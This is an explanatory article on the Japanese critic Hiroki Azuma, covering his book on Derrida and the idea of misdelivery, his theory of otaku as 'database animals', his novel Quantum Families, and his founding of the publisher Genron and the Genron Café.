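# Hiroki Azuma: Derrida scholar, critic of otaku culture and founder of Genron

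## Who is Hiroki Azuma, and what did his book on Derrida argue?

Hiroki Azuma (born 1971) is a Japanese philosopher, critic and novelist. He made his name in 1998 with a book on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. In 2001 he reached a far larger readership with a theory of otaku, the devoted fans of anime, manga and games, and in 2010 he founded the Tokyo publishing and events company Genron. *Azuma Hiroki's Quantum Families and the Limits Japanese Postmodernism* (Howard, 2020) quotes the scholar Takeshi Kadobayashi, who called him "one of the most influential public intellectuals in Japan". Readers abroad know mainly the otaku book, but much of his later writing draws on the Derrida book, especially its idea of misdelivery (gohai), in which a message or encounter reaches someone it was not meant for, with results nobody planned.

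### Criticism and the boom in French theory

Japanese publishers usually bill Azuma as a critic, a word with a broader meaning in Japanese than in English. Criticism (hihyō) is a genre of essays and books for general readers that combines literary criticism, philosophy and social comment. Mühleder and Purkarthofer, in *Practicing Criticism*, trace the term to a philosophical dictionary of 1881 and explain the genre by its market. Commercial houses, not university presses, are at the centre of Japanese humanities publishing, and their editors choose books with sales in mind, so a critic has to hold readers who know nothing of his field. Critics also argue in public, in rival journal articles or in round-table talks that magazines print. The label alone proves little, because so many people have it; a 1990 directory of critics listed 2,007 names. Azuma has described a narrower use of the term.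 In a passage that Mühleder and Purkarthofer quote, he wrote that since the 1980s hihyō has meant a style of scholarship steeped in postmodernism, post-colonialism and cultural studies, roughly what English speakers call "theory".

That narrower sense came out of a boom in French philosophy. From the late 1970s, the monthly *Gendai Shisō* ("Contemporary Thought") presented French philosophers to Japanese readers in a series of special issues. In 1983 Akira Asada, then 26, published *Structure and Power*, a guide to structuralist and post-structuralist thought. It became a bestseller, and the press named the trend "New Academism". Derrida was part of it, at least as a celebrity. In 1986 he held a public conversation with the novelist Kenji Nakagami at the Pompidou Centre in Paris, after a symposium at which Asada and the critic Kōjin Karatani spoke. A Tokyo literary magazine printed the conversation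 the next year. According to *たった一つの、私のものではない「日本語」* (松田 [Matsuda], 2024), readers treated it as another episode of New Academism, and hardly anyone examined what the two men had said.

Karatani, born in 1941, was the older and more searching figure. He began with an essay on the novelist Natsume Sōseki and went on to ask what holds together a system such as a national literature, a currency or a formal language. With Asada he edited *Hihyō kūkan* ("Critical Space"), the leading theory journal of the 1990s. In *後311之日本的思想* (2013), the text of a lecture on Japanese thought after the 2011 earthquake, Azuma calls him perhaps Japan's greatest living critic and explains how his early detachment appealed to a younger reader. Karatani then read Marx for the theory of money and treated the success or failure of revolution as secondary. Azuma was especially fond of *Introspection and Retrospection*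 (1985), a work of pure philosophy that discusses neither novels nor social issues. When Karatani turned to political commitment in the 1990s, Azuma felt increasingly out of step with him, and he now describes himself as something like a disciple whom the master threw out.

### From the lecture hall to the doctorate

Azuma's discipleship under Karatani began in 1993, when he was attending Karatani's lecture series at Hosei University in Tokyo and handed him an essay on Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist who documented the Soviet labour camps. Fandom's *Hiroki Azuma* lists this essay as his publishing debut. The essay's subtitle, "The Feel of Probability", points to chance, the subject of the book that followed.

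*Hihyō kūkan* published Azuma's articles on Derrida between late 1994 and early 1998. The literary publisher Shinchōsha released them as a book in 1998, titled *Ontological, Postal: On Jacques Derrida*, and the same work earned him a doctorate at the University of Tokyo. The biographical note attached to Azuma's lecture dates the degree to 1998, while others give 1999. Japan's academic year starts in April, so a degree awarded in the first months of 1999 would belong to the 1998 academic year, which may explain the difference.

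Azuma's dissertation on Derrida, one of the most difficult philosophers of the twentieth century, first appeared in a magazine for paying readers.

### One gap or many accidents

Azuma starts from a puzzle about Derrida's career. In 1967 Derrida published three books that are difficult but proceed by argument. They set out deconstruction, his way of reading texts to show that they depend on what they try to exclude. The standard example is speech and writing. Philosophers since Plato had treated writing as a poor copy of living speech, because a written sentence can circulate without its author and be misunderstood. Derrida answered that a spoken word works as a word only because other people can repeat it elsewhere, in the speaker's absence, so speech has from the start the feature that philosophers held against writing.

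Derrida then changed his style and stopped making straightforward arguments. *Glas* (1974) sets a commentary on Hegel beside one on Jean Genet in parallel columns. *The Post Card* (1980) opens with more than two hundred pages of postcards to an unnamed lover. In *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility*, Teraoka (2017) writes that most scholars concentrated on the early logical works or the late political ones and undervalued those in between, which they took for a kind of performance. Azuma thought these neglected books contained a theory, a second form of deconstruction that Derrida could not express in his earlier style.

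The book's title names both forms. Azuma calls one "logical-ontological", and also "negative-theological"; the other is "postal", or in full "postal-psychoanalytic".

Negative theology is the tradition of speaking about God only by saying what God is not, on the view that God is beyond every description. Azuma compares it with a kind of deconstruction in which the critic takes a system of meaning, such as a language, a metaphysics or a legal order, and follows its rules until they produce a point that they cannot settle. Nobody can name or state that point inside the system, yet the system depends on it. The critic then uses this central point to unsettle everything around it. Azuma finds this pattern in the early Derrida, in Heidegger and in the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan.

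The problem with this view is that speaking of *the* gap in a system assumes the system is a single whole. If nobody can say anything about the gap except that something is missing, then a mistranslation, a forgotten name and a lost archive all become signs of the same absence, whatever their causes. No particular failure can disturb the system, because the theory has already made failure its hidden foundation. The critic who set out to undo the system ends up making it absolute, with the absence in the role God once had.

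One could dispute whether this is fair to Derrida. He knew the comparison with negative theology and wrote an essay on it, "How to Avoid Speaking: Denials". Sampath (2026), in *Speaking about Derrida's “How to Avoid Speaking”*, reads that essay as showing that deconstruction resembles theology, positive or negative, but differs from it at the deepest level. Azuma's case, however, requires only that Derrida's early texts permit a negative-theological reading, not that Derrida was a negative theologian. Azuma could point to many readers, at Yale as well as in Tokyo, who had read them that way.

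The postal alternative begins from the plainer observation that messages travel through sorting offices, copyists, translators, telephone lines and memories, each of which can fail in its own way and at its own time. Some messages arrive as intended, while others arrive late, in pieces or at the wrong address. These failures are separate accidents with many causes, rather than effects of a single gap.

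Derrida, and Azuma after him, took their working example from a dispute over the letter in Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter." In the story, a minister steals a compromising letter from the queen in front of her, and the detective Dupin steals it back. Lacan, who built a seminar on the story in the 1950s, noted that we never learn what the letter contains and that its contents do not matter. In his reading, whoever holds the letter falls into a certain position, so the minister, once he has it, becomes as blind as the people he robbed. The letter follows a fixed circuit and returns to where it belongs, which is why Lacan said that a letter always arrives at its destination.

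Derrida objected that a letter is a piece of paper, which someone can tear up, burn or leave in a drawer. A letter may always fail to arrive, and this possibility affects even the letters that do arrive, since their arrival was never certain. This claim is weaker than the maxim that a letter always arrives, and also weaker than the opposite maxim, that no letter ever arrives, with which it is easily confused. The opposite maxim would be negative theology again, with universal failure in place of universal success. For Azuma, the weakness of Derrida's claim is what matters, because it means that whether a letter arrives depends on its particular journey.

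Suppose a hundred people each post a letter. Ninety arrive. Of the rest, one burns in a van, one goes to a stranger with the same surname who answers it, and one lies in a depot for thirty years until a granddaughter opens it. These cases don't matter on Lacan's account, because the structure has already assigned every letter its place, but they are the interesting ones on the postal account. The stranger who answers has entered a correspondence that neither party could have intended. This is misdelivery. Azuma regrets failures of communication but also values them, because such accidents let people meet someone outside the circle they were addressing.

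Lacan's maxim can be defended as the critic Barbara Johnson, whom Teraoka cites in a note, restated it: a letter's destination is wherever it arrives. But then no letter could go astray. A letter is misdelivered only if it arrives somewhere other than the address on the envelope. Azuma's theory therefore keeps the sender's intention, but only as something that events can fail to match. Howard's gloss, that reception "never entirely coincides" with what the sender meant, loses some of this. It makes every message fail slightly and in the same way, which is closer to the position Azuma was attacking.

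To explain what happens to the letters that go missing, Azuma turns from Lacan to Freud. Teraoka thinks one could read the whole book as a rescue of Freud's unconscious from Lacan's. For Lacan, the unconscious is structured like a language and arranged around one lack. Azuma prefers Freud's comparison of the mind with the "mystic writing-pad", a children's toy made of a celluloid sheet and waxed paper over a slab of wax. When someone lifts the sheets, the writing vanishes from view, but the grooves left by the stylus remain in the wax. Azuma argues that experiences that never became words are likewise stored and come back at odd moments, each with its own delay. Teraoka calls this store a "dead-stock postal space", something like the room where a post office keeps mail it could not deliver.

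This also explains Derrida's style. An ordinary argument can demonstrate a logical gap, but to show letters going astray, Derrida wrote letters and let them go astray. Azuma did not imitate him, and explained why at a round table printed in *Hihyō kūkan* in 1999. He said that no style makes a text postal, because whom it reaches and how they read it depend only on what happens after it leaves the author. He therefore writes plainly, as though everything could be said.

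Asada, who was at the table, asked Azuma whether delivery being a matter of luck meant that an author should just write conscientiously and let the text go, like a message in a bottle. Azuma replied that he took writing seriously but could not accept that texts vanish because nobody reads them. He said a "plus alpha" was needed: the critic had to help circulate his own work, even if this looked like business. Eleven years later he founded a company. Asada's position is more strictly logical, since Azuma's theory doesn't explain how to produce lucky accidents, and a publicity campaign aims, if anything, at planned deliveries. But chance deliveries are more likely in some postal systems than in others, and an author can reasonably try to improve the odds.

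### Praise, a prize and a quarrel over Gödel

Asada had praised the book generously. In a comment that Shinchōsha printed on its wrapper, he admitted that his own *Structure and Power* now belonged entirely to the past.

The book also won the 1999 Suntory Prize for Social Sciences and Humanities, in the category for thought and history. English-language profiles often call this a "literary prize", but the official name, as given in Tobunken's *The 40th Suntory Prize for Social Sciences and Humanities Recipients Announced* (2025), is broader. Combined Academic Publishers' *Hiroki Azuma* dates the award to 2000, but サントリー文化財団 (the Suntory Foundation) lists the book among its winners for 1999. According to the foundation's *第46回 サントリー学芸賞決定* (2024), the jury looks for original research and criticism that thinks broadly about society and culture, and considers works published since January of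 the previous year. If the same rule applied in 2000, a book from 1998 was too old for that year's prize.

The best-known objection came from someone outside philosophy, the translator and essayist Hiroo Yamagata, who charged that Azuma had misread Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Kurt Gödel's 1931 result is now usually presented as two theorems, as it is in 中村 (Nakamura), *〈数学の無尽蔵性〉と二つの哲学*. Both concern formal systems that are consistent, strong enough for elementary arithmetic, and built on axioms that a mechanical procedure could list. Every such system has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute (the first theorem), and no such system can prove its own consistency (the second).

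Gödel proved the first incompleteness theorem by giving each formula a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G equivalent to "G has no proof in this system". A proof of G would make the system inconsistent, so a consistent system has none. To show that G can't be refuted either, Gödel assumed a slightly stronger form of consistency. J. Barkley Rosser later removed the need for that assumption by using a different sentence. These results don't imply that mathematics is baseless, and they don't apply directly to languages or philosophies, which are not formal systems with listed axioms. Some formal theories, such as the elementary algebra of the real numbers, are complete.

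Azuma inherited the comparison from Karatani, who had used Gödel in *Architecture as Metaphor* (1983) to argue that all formal systems, including mathematics, lack a ground. According to *柄谷行人の現在* ("Kōjin Karatani Now"), an essay on Karatani's later work, the historian of mathematics Chikara Sasaki called his reading of Gödel's theorem a "complete misunderstanding". In *Ontological, Postal*, Azuma uses Gödel's name for the logical-ontological kind of deconstruction, which drives a system to its undecidable point.

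Azuma's argument depends on Gödel less than the fuss suggests, because Gödel illustrates the position Azuma wants to leave. The postal half rests on Derrida's reply to Lacan and on Freud's writing-pad, so it would survive without Gödel. The problem is in the diagnosis, where Azuma needs formal deconstruction to end in one gap, and Gödel's theorem does not yield just one. If the undecidable sentence G is added to the axioms, the enlarged system has an undecidable sentence of its own, and adding that one leads to another, without end. Gödel drew from this the thesis that mathematics is inexhaustible, which is Nakamura's subject. There is therefore already plurality on the side where Azuma placed the single lack. Gödel was a bad choice of example, but Azuma's objection to thinkers who do argue from a single lack still holds.

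Philosophers have continued to discuss the book. In February 2010 the University of Tokyo's centre for philosophy held an evening event on Azuma's work in the eleven years since its publication. UTCP's programme, *『クォンタム・ファミリーズ』から『存在論的、郵便的』へ* (2010), lists two younger philosophers, Masaya Chiba and Kōichirō Kokubun, as his respondents. Howard considers Azuma's later cultural criticism insufficiently rigorous and too reliant on sound bites, but exempts the Derrida study and judges the later work against it.

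On 2 September 2023, a Japanese research group on deconstruction held a symposium on the book at Senshu University in Tokyo. Azuma attended, and the group discussed it alongside his new book on correctability, the way rules and communities last by being revised. 読書人 published the proceedings in May 2024 as *25年後の東浩紀* ("Hiroki Azuma 25 Years On"), a 362-page volume with nine contributors. Its editor, the Derrida scholar Yūsuke Miyazaki, had commented mainly on the new book at the symposium. He returned to *Ontological, Postal* afterwards, and his new reading of it forms the last part of the volume.

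## What did "Database Animals" claim about otaku and society?

In 2001, Azuma published an inexpensive paperback about anime and video games, known in English as *Otaku: Japan's Database Animals*. Its Japanese title means "Animalizing Postmodernity: Japanese Society Seen through Otaku". He argued that fans in the late 1990s had stopped looking for a larger story behind the things they enjoyed. Instead, they took pleasure in the stock parts of characters, which artists could recombine endlessly. He thought the rest of society was heading the same way.

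### From Derrida to anime

Azuma was a fan himself. In 1998 Asada introduced him to readers as a philosopher in his mid-twenties with anime posters in his room and a beard modelled on an anime director's. Asada wrote that his own generation had taken up popular culture mostly as a gesture, whereas Azuma had a real passion for it. Shinchōsha left these remarks off the wrapper of the Derrida book and printed only the praise.

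He also had a tactical reason. In a preface to the English edition of *Otaku*, Azuma (2009) recalls that Karatani and Asada had quickly lost influence by the late 1990s, and that works of theory were losing readers too. He hoped to revive criticism with a new subject and a new public, so he drew on the critic Eiji Ōtsuka and the sociologist Shinji Miyadai, whom theorists had mostly ignored, and left Karatani out.

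The subject was close to taboo. Tsutomu Miyazaki had murdered several young girls in 1988 and 1989, and after his arrest the press linked his crimes to otaku. One weekly described them as people without basic communication skills. Some fans responded with defiant pride, and in 1996 the critic Toshio Okada declared otaku a new type of human being with an "evolved vision". A well-known critic fiercely opposed Azuma's plan for the book, and many fans distrusted anyone who came from a theory journal. Asada mocked the project in advance as a "J-turn", a retreat into Japaneseness.

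That was a poor guess, because in the first chapter Azuma attacks the idea that otaku culture is purely Japanese. Okada and the artist Takashi Murakami had traced it back to the Edo period (1603–1868). Azuma replied that "between the otaku and Japan lies the United States". His main example is limited animation, which uses only eight drawings per second. American artists had adopted it in the 1940s as an alternative to Disney's realism. Osamu Tezuka used it for *Astro Boy* because television budgets were small, and by the 1970s Japanese animators had turned this way of saving money into a style. If otaku culture grew out of imported consumer culture, Azuma could treat it as a local case of a change in all rich societies.

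### From hidden worlds to a database

The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard had named that change in 1979. He argued that people no longer believed in grand narratives, the stories shared by a whole society, such as progress or revolution, that give individual events their meaning. Someone who believes in progress, for example, sees a new railway as a step towards a better world. Azuma added that otaku had replaced these narratives with fiction, and that each generation had done so differently. The first, born around 1960, grew up with the space sagas *Space Battleship Yamato* and *Mobile Suit Gundam*. The second, born around 1970, inherited a richer version of the same culture. The third, born around 1980, was at junior high school when *Neon Genesis Evangelion* became a hit in 1995, and the book is mainly about this group.

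Azuma relied on Ōtsuka's 1989 theory of "narrative consumption" to describe the older fans. Ōtsuka's best-known example was Bikkuriman, a chocolate that children bought for the sticker in the packet. Each sticker showed a character and gave a scrap of information. A child who collected enough could piece together a whole mythology, and Ōtsuka thought children were really paying for this hidden world. Anyone who knew its rules could also invent new episodes. *Gundam* fans behaved similarly when they insisted that every series and model kit fit one consistent history.

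Azuma thought that *Evangelion* fans had dropped this last requirement. Many cared little about the history of its world and preferred to draw its heroine Rei Ayanami, often in erotic scenes unrelated to the plot. He used the term "database consumption" for enjoying recombinable elements of characters and settings instead of a story or the worldview behind it. In Ōtsuka's model, by contrast, the worldview limits what can be added. A new *Gundam* episode may contradict the established chronology, whereas cat ears can go on any character in any plot.

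Di Gi Charat is Azuma's clearest case. *La culture manga et ses fétiches* (Hoquet, 2008), a review of the French edition, opens with a description of her as a girl in a maid's costume with antennae, cat ears and large bells. She began in 1998 as the mascot of Gamers, a chain of shops selling anime and game goods, so she had no story at first. Her owners gave her an anime series and a background only after commercials had made her popular.

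Azuma points out that Di Gi Charat's ears, bells, costume and antenna-like tufts of hair had each appeared on earlier characters and already had admirers. He calls such features moe-elements, from *moe*, the fans' word for the affection that a character or a detail arouses. Her designers could simply combine features that worked, here in almost comic excess, without knowing who she was or where she came from. On Ōtsuka's model, a fan who bought a Di Gi Charat figurine would be buying a piece of her world, whereas on Azuma's, the purchase leads the fan to other characters with the same ears. Fans had even built a website, TINAMI, where they could search for pictures by ticking the features they liked.

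This changes what counts as a copy. According to an essay on Azuma in Public Seminar, he places derivative works on the surface, a database of characters and settings below them, and a database of moe-elements at the bottom. An amateur's drawing of Di Gi Charat and an official one are both on the surface. Fans judge each by how well it uses the database, so the official drawing has no automatic advantage.

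Stock parts are much older than anime. Ōtsuka himself compared fan works with kabuki, whose playwrights also varied a fixed "world". Azuma's claim therefore depends on his further assertion that nothing lies behind the parts, and *Evangelion* fits that assertion poorly. The essay in Public Seminar points out that Rei Ayanami has the name of a Japanese warship from the Second World War, which suggests that a viewer who looks can still find some history behind her. Di Gi Charat supports his argument better because she started with nothing behind her.

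In 2001, the same year Azuma's book appeared, the media theorist Lev Manovich published *The Language of New Media*, which treats the database and the narrative as rival ways of ordering the world. Schäfer and Roth (2012), in *Book Review*, find "surprisingly similar ideas" in the two books. They object that Manovich's book became a standard work worldwide while Azuma's was not translated into English for eight years, but they do not allege borrowing. The ideas overlap only partly, since Manovich mainly explains how digital media work, while Azuma's database shapes how a fan sees even a plastic figurine.

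### Human desire and animal need

The "animals" of the title come from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-French philosopher who lectured on Hegel in the 1930s. Kojève distinguished need from desire. An animal that needs food is satisfied once it eats, but humans also desire the desire of other people, above all their recognition, and no object can permanently satisfy that. People fight and work for recognition, and their struggle creates history. Kojève thought that if the struggle ended, humans would survive only as contented animals.

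In a footnote to a later edition, Kojève claimed that American consumers, who could take whatever they wanted, had already returned to animality. He visited Japan in 1959 and saw another possible ending there, which he called snobbery. In his view, the Japanese kept up forms and rituals that had lost their content, and a person who would die for a point of etiquette was not an animal. Azuma's translators consider both portraits insensitive to the history of the two countries. Japanese postmodernists of the 1980s had been flattered by Kojève's view of Japan. Azuma argued instead that Japan had also become animalized as it turned into a consumer society on the American model.

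He fitted this to a history of postwar Japan in three periods. In the age of ideals, from 1945 to 1970, people still believed in a grand narrative. In the age of fiction, from 1970 to 1995, they knew that such narratives were invented but held on to them anyway, much as Kojève's snob keeps up an empty ritual. The animal age began in 1995, the year of *Evangelion* and of the Aum Shinrikyō cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Azuma took the scheme from the sociologist Masachi Ōsawa, who had used the first two names. After a series of conversations with Azuma, Ōsawa called the third period the "age of impossibility" instead.

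The person of the third period is the database animal, who has two habits. One is to consume small stories for quick emotion. Azuma cites the studio Key, whose games combine popular moe-elements so that players can cry efficiently. The other is to look behind the stories for the parts they are made from, as when players extract the picture files from a game and make new works with them. In the modern era, a small story led to a large one. A novel about a poor family, for example, might give its reader a view of history. The database animal's emotional response to a story has no such connection to its interest in the parts.

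Azuma's model for this split is the novel game, a long illustrated text on a computer in which the player's choices send the plot down different branches. Sakai (2020), in *偶有性の感覚と「生の技法」* ("The Sense of Contingency and the 'Art of Living'"), explains that Azuma saw two attitudes in its players. They know that the hero's fate depends on a few clicks and could easily have been different, yet they weep over each ending as if it were the only one possible. Azuma calls this state "dissociated" because the two attitudes exist side by side without connecting.

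Ōsawa thought these fans craved company, and he pointed to the Comic Market, a huge fair where amateurs sell their comics to one another. Azuma had allowed for this. Howard reports that he regarded such ties as temporary, because fans could take them up or drop them at will. But that does not quite show that fans did without recognition. A person who spends months on a comic and takes it to a fair wants other people to admire it, and that is desire in Kojève's sense, even if the artist can drop those ties afterwards.

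His evidence was also narrow. The translators define otaku as "usually males" between about 18 and 40, and Azuma concentrates on the youngest of them and on games in which a male hero courts a series of girls. Women have long made up a large part of Japanese fandom, and many write and draw romances between male characters from existing series. In that work, the relationship matters at least as much as any list of features. A theory that started from their comics might have given stories a larger place. Azuma modestly offered his thesis as a tool that readers could apply from their own positions, but in the same passage he referred to "our era", which is a broader claim. Larger samples now exist, and Zoltan Kacsuk has revisited the book using data that fans compiled on anime, manga and games, in *Japan's contemporary media*, edited by Roth, Yoshida and Picard.

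### Did stories lose their hold?

The book had sold more than 63,000 copies in Japan by March 2008, and by 2024 there were more than 100,000 in print. It has been translated into Korean, French, English and Chinese. Steinberg (2011) wrote in *Book Review* that Azuma had added something new to a debate on the postmodern that was "rather moribund" in Japan by 2001. Azuma remarks that it was scandalous for a critic to write about otaku in 2001, but that by 2007 a critic could expect to be reproached for not appreciating them.

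In the 2001 book, Azuma had accepted that small stories survive, denying only that they led to anything larger. But he still had to explain why otaku, if they were animals, kept consuming so many stories, including some extremely long novel games. He takes up this "will for narrative" in the sequel, *The Birth of Game-like Realism* (2007), more than half of which consists of close readings of individual works.

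Azuma was again arguing with Ōtsuka, who held that fiction with cartoon-like characters could still convey mortality if it let them suffer and die, but that games could not, because a player whose heroine dies can start again. Azuma answered that some games take away the power that restarting usually gives the player. In *Air* (2000), no choice in the final part can save the heroine. In *Ever 17* (2002), the player turns out to be a figure in the plot, and one of the characters ignores the player's choices and finds a way to save everyone. Novelists had borrowed the idea of restarting. In Hiroshi Sakurazaka's *All You Need Is Kill* (2004), a young soldier repeats the same battle until a last round that he cannot repeat and in which somebody must die. Works like these make readers feel what is lost in choosing one life out of many.

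The book ends with a discussion of Ōtarō Maijō's novel *Tsukumojūku*, in which three copies of the hero face a choice between a comfortable fantasy and reality. One leaves the fantasy, one stays, and the third means to leave eventually but for now affirms the life in front of him. Azuma sides with the third. He concludes that people live among stories that could have gone otherwise, and that they can know this and still treat the present moment as real. Some younger fans found Azuma's book conservative and dull.

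Sakai credits Azuma with an advance, because the third hero is at least aware of the split that the fan of 2001 lived with unthinkingly. But Sakai doubts that readers learn much from *All You Need Is Kill*. Only someone who seriously hoped to control the future could be startled by its warning, and most fans had given up that hope long before. The web novels of the 2010s weaken the argument further. Their heroes die, wake up in a fantasy world and often know its clichés from the start because they have read the same novels as the audience, so writers no longer need a time loop to give a character the player's point of view.

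Kagawa (2024), in *真理が語れない時代に再考する物語の役割* ("The role of narrative in an age without truth"), still uses Azuma's scheme to describe the present, but disputes his advice to keep fiction and bodily life unconnected and in balance. Kagawa argues that this works while needs are easy to meet, but that in a serious illness or a disaster, people look for a story that can hold their lives together. With no shared standard of truth, they may settle on a conspiracy theory. Kagawa prefers the approach of the sociologist Arthur Frank, who encouraged sick people to tell stories that begin from what their bodies feel. The objection leaves Azuma's description of fans largely intact, but shows that their indifference to larger meanings may depend on good health and quiet times.

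### A novel about choosing one world

Azuma next tried out these ideas in fiction. *Quantum Families* ran in the literary magazine *Shinchō* from May 2008, came out as a book in 2009 and won the Mishima Yukio Prize in 2010. Its hero, Yukito Ashifune, is a disappointed writer and university teacher in 2008. Technology from the 2030s allows people in parallel worlds to reach one another, though badly, and a call from one future draws him into danger. In an almost literal misdelivery, he finds himself in the life of another Ashifune, who has a successful career, a happier marriage and a small daughter.

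At first he behaves like the fan described in the 2001 book, thinking of himself as a "game player" and of his wife and child as characters. Then he learns that a follower of the other Ashifune's political blog is about to attack the shopping mall where they are, and he is desperate to save them. Later he decides to give up all other worlds and stay in one with these particular people. His wife, who comes from yet another timeline, refuses to join him. Howard compares her with the character in *Ever 17* who disobeys the player, and notes that the novel also has a hidden player, a descendant in 2064 who has been arranging events.

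Howard also traces the plot to the philosopher Saul Kripke, whom Azuma had discussed in *Ontological, Postal* and whose name appears in the novel's fictional technology. Kripke argued that a name is not shorthand for a list of facts. Aristotle would still be Aristotle even if he turned out never to have taught Alexander the Great. This marks a limit to the database theory. Di Gi Charat is little more than her list of features, so a designer could replace her with another girl who had the same ones, but Ashifune discovers that he cannot think of his daughter in that way.

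Howard is less happy with the politics. Ashifune can commit himself to people, but commitment to an idea leads to terrorism. The would-be bomber's name, Nagisa, and the wife's family name, Ōshima, together form the name of the radical film director Nagisa Ōshima. Ashifune also infers that capitalism is inevitable because he finds Coca-Cola in every world he visits. Howard admits that this remark is probably flippant, and it is weak evidence of Azuma's own views. The plot is better evidence, since no political conviction in it does any good. Howard contrasts this with the French philosopher Alain Badiou, who defends commitment to equality but also condemns those who claim the right to decide who belongs to the cause, so one can reject terrorism without rejecting political ideas.

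By the time he gave a lecture a year after the 2011 earthquake, Azuma had become critical of the culture he had described. In the lecture, he connected "animalized desire" and game-like realism with a postwar Japan that had tried and failed to resist American power and then avoided growing up.

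## Why did Azuma leave university posts and build Genron?

Azuma started his company in 2010, while he still held university jobs, which he gave up over the following years. He wanted to publish without needing a large publisher's approval and to reach people who would never enrol in a seminar. The company, now called Genron, has survived for sixteen years, though not comfortably, and Azuma no longer heads it.

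### A run of academic posts

In 2003 Azuma became a professor at the International University of Japan. He worked at its Center for Global Communications (GLOCOM), a Tokyo institute that studied the information society, and was its deputy director. He was also a research fellow at Stanford University's Japan Center and a visiting associate professor in information studies at the University of Tokyo. The University of Tokyo appointment must have begun before April 2007, when Japanese universities dropped his title there, *jokyōju*. In 2006 he joined the Tokyo Institute of Technology as a specially appointed professor at its Center for the Study of World Civilizations. His last post of this period was as a professor at Waseda University, also in Tokyo.

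Azuma's job at Tokyo Tech probably ended between 2013 and 2019, although many profiles still list the university as his employer. In June 2013, the author note to his lecture on Japanese thought after the earthquake listed Tokyo Tech as his current employer and Waseda as a former one. A 2019 University of Tokyo poster for the seventieth anniversary of its Komaba college calls him a critic, a writer, the founder of Genron and the editor of its journal, but mentions no professorship. The job can't have lasted beyond October 2024, when Tokyo Tech merged with another university and took a new name.

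He was still teaching at Waseda in 2012. Since the Japanese academic year ends in March, he most likely left in March 2013, a few weeks after his company opened a venue for public debates.

### A publisher of his own

From 2008, Azuma and the sociologist Akihiro Kitada edited the journal *Shisō Chizu* ("Map of Thought") for NHK Publishing, the book arm of Japan's public broadcaster. Its five issues covered Japan, generations, architecture, imagination and social criticism. In 2010, Azuma and a few others founded Contectures, a limited liability company, to publish a successor, *Shisō Chizu β*.

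In Giant Robot's *Genron*, an interview from about 2012, Naoki Matsuyama, who ran the company's translations, said that Azuma wanted more editorial freedom and that the group believed intellectual life could flourish outside the "molding rigidity" of universities. Matsuyama compared the company to the private school of Dutch studies that the reformer Yukichi Fukuzawa opened in the nineteenth century, though the comparison is a little awkward because that school became Keio University.

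Matsuyama also said that Genron was meant to be a commercial company, since a business that needs a broad readership has to write in language anyone can follow. But Japanese criticism already depended on commercial publishers, so this alone doesn't explain why Azuma needed a new one. Azuma gives a fuller reason in *Genron Senki* (roughly "Genron's War Chronicle", 2020), a memoir of the company's first decade. The subtitle refers to creating an "audience for knowledge", by which he means people who don't write philosophy or criticism themselves but follow it regularly and pay for it, as theatregoers pay for plays. A large publisher sells each book separately, and a free website depends on clicks, which reward whatever provokes people fastest. A modest number of regular customers can support slower work, including work they didn't know they wanted.

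Contectures therefore set up a supporters' club early on and sent its members a magazine every two months. The club still exists as the Genron Tomo no Kai ("Friends of Genron").

The first issue of the new journal was partly about shopping malls, which Japanese intellectuals tended to despise. The sociologist Atsushi Miura had called the identical suburbs around them *fasuto fūdo*, a pun on the English "food" and a Japanese word for local climate and culture. The editors thought that malls might give Japanese readers something in common with people abroad, because malls were spreading everywhere. In the same issue, Azuma brought together Naoki Inose, then vice-governor of Tokyo, who supported a bill to restrict erotic drawings of children, and Takashi Murakami, who feared that it would stifle artists. Azuma wanted them to work out in conversation what the problem was.

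The earthquake of March 2011 gave the next issue its subject. A few days after the earthquake, Azuma wrote in the *New York Times* that people were, for once, proud to be Japanese. Matsuyama recalls that reactions on social networks soon changed Azuma's mind. Azuma came to think that the Japanese were *bara bara*, or fragmented, and had no shared language for discussing something as serious as a nuclear accident.

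Matsuyama had visited Namie, a town near the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the day before the government closed it. The lights were still on, and loudspeakers played the five o'clock music that tells children to go home. In a primary school he saw the children's bags but no children. Contectures hired more translators and set out to translate the whole disaster issue into English, as a record of how people were coping.

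"Genron", which means public speech or debate, was at first the name of the company's English-language website. The company adopted it as its own name in 2012 and gave it to a new journal in 2015, which replaced *Shisō Chizu β*. Azuma's *Philosophy of the Tourist* appeared in March 2017 as issue zero of the journal. It won the Mainichi Publishing Culture Award, a considerable success for such a small publisher, and an enlarged edition followed in June 2023.

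Genron's leaflet advertising that edition to booksellers also shows how the company distributes its books. Most go through Transview, which supplies shops directly and lets them return unsold copies at any time. Shops that order through a wholesaler instead can't return what they buy. Being able to return copies matters to booksellers who are unsure whether a philosophy book will sell locally.

### Debates at the Genron Café

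The Genron Café opened on 1 February 2013 in Gotanda, a business district of Tokyo. It is a small hall with a stage, and people pay to hear discussions there or watch them online. At the first event, Azuma and the programmer Ryō Shimizu talked about Azuma's recent book on democracy.

webゲンロン's *来たるべき10年のために* (2023) describes a broadcast ten years later in which Azuma and Yōko Ueda, by then head of the company, looked through old recordings and were amazed at how dark the picture was. The early programme had included a beer hall and an evening for reading out the audience's thoughts, and Azuma once had his head shaved on stage during a live broadcast. He admitted that some of this had been aimless. But several people who later shaped the company had appeared in those first months, including the teachers of its manga course and a developer involved in its video platform.

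Discussions at the café often last for hours. In *Genron Senki*, Azuma defends their length by arguing that speakers first get through what they have prepared and only then say things they had not planned. A university lecture or a magazine round table usually stops before that point. The long format applies his idea of misdelivery by leaving time for unexpected remarks. Few people have that many hours free in an evening, though recordings help with this.

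The recordings also preserve what happens at the café. During the anniversary broadcast, Azuma said that public movements in Japan over the previous decade had mostly been "festivals" that anyone could join, which drew crowds quickly but were soon forgotten. He wanted the café to last, and to leave traces even if it closed, so speakers sign its walls. One pillar has the names of the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu, the novelist Natsuhiko Kyōgoku, the writer Masaru Satō and the hurdler Dai Tamesue.

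Ueda compared the problem with her earlier work at Waseda's theatre museum. Because a performance leaves nothing behind, the museum collected everything around it, from printed programmes and props to the belongings of dead actors. Signatures and videos similarly preserve traces of a conversation.

Matsuyama spoke in about 2012 of a school for young people who wanted to write criticism, but Genron did not open one until 2015, under the critic Atsushi Sasaki. In 2016 it added a course in writing science fiction, led by the translator and editor Nozomi Ōmori. Genron has also taught art and manga. Azuma and the two course leaders turned the first year of each writing course into a book so that people who had not attended could follow the lessons.

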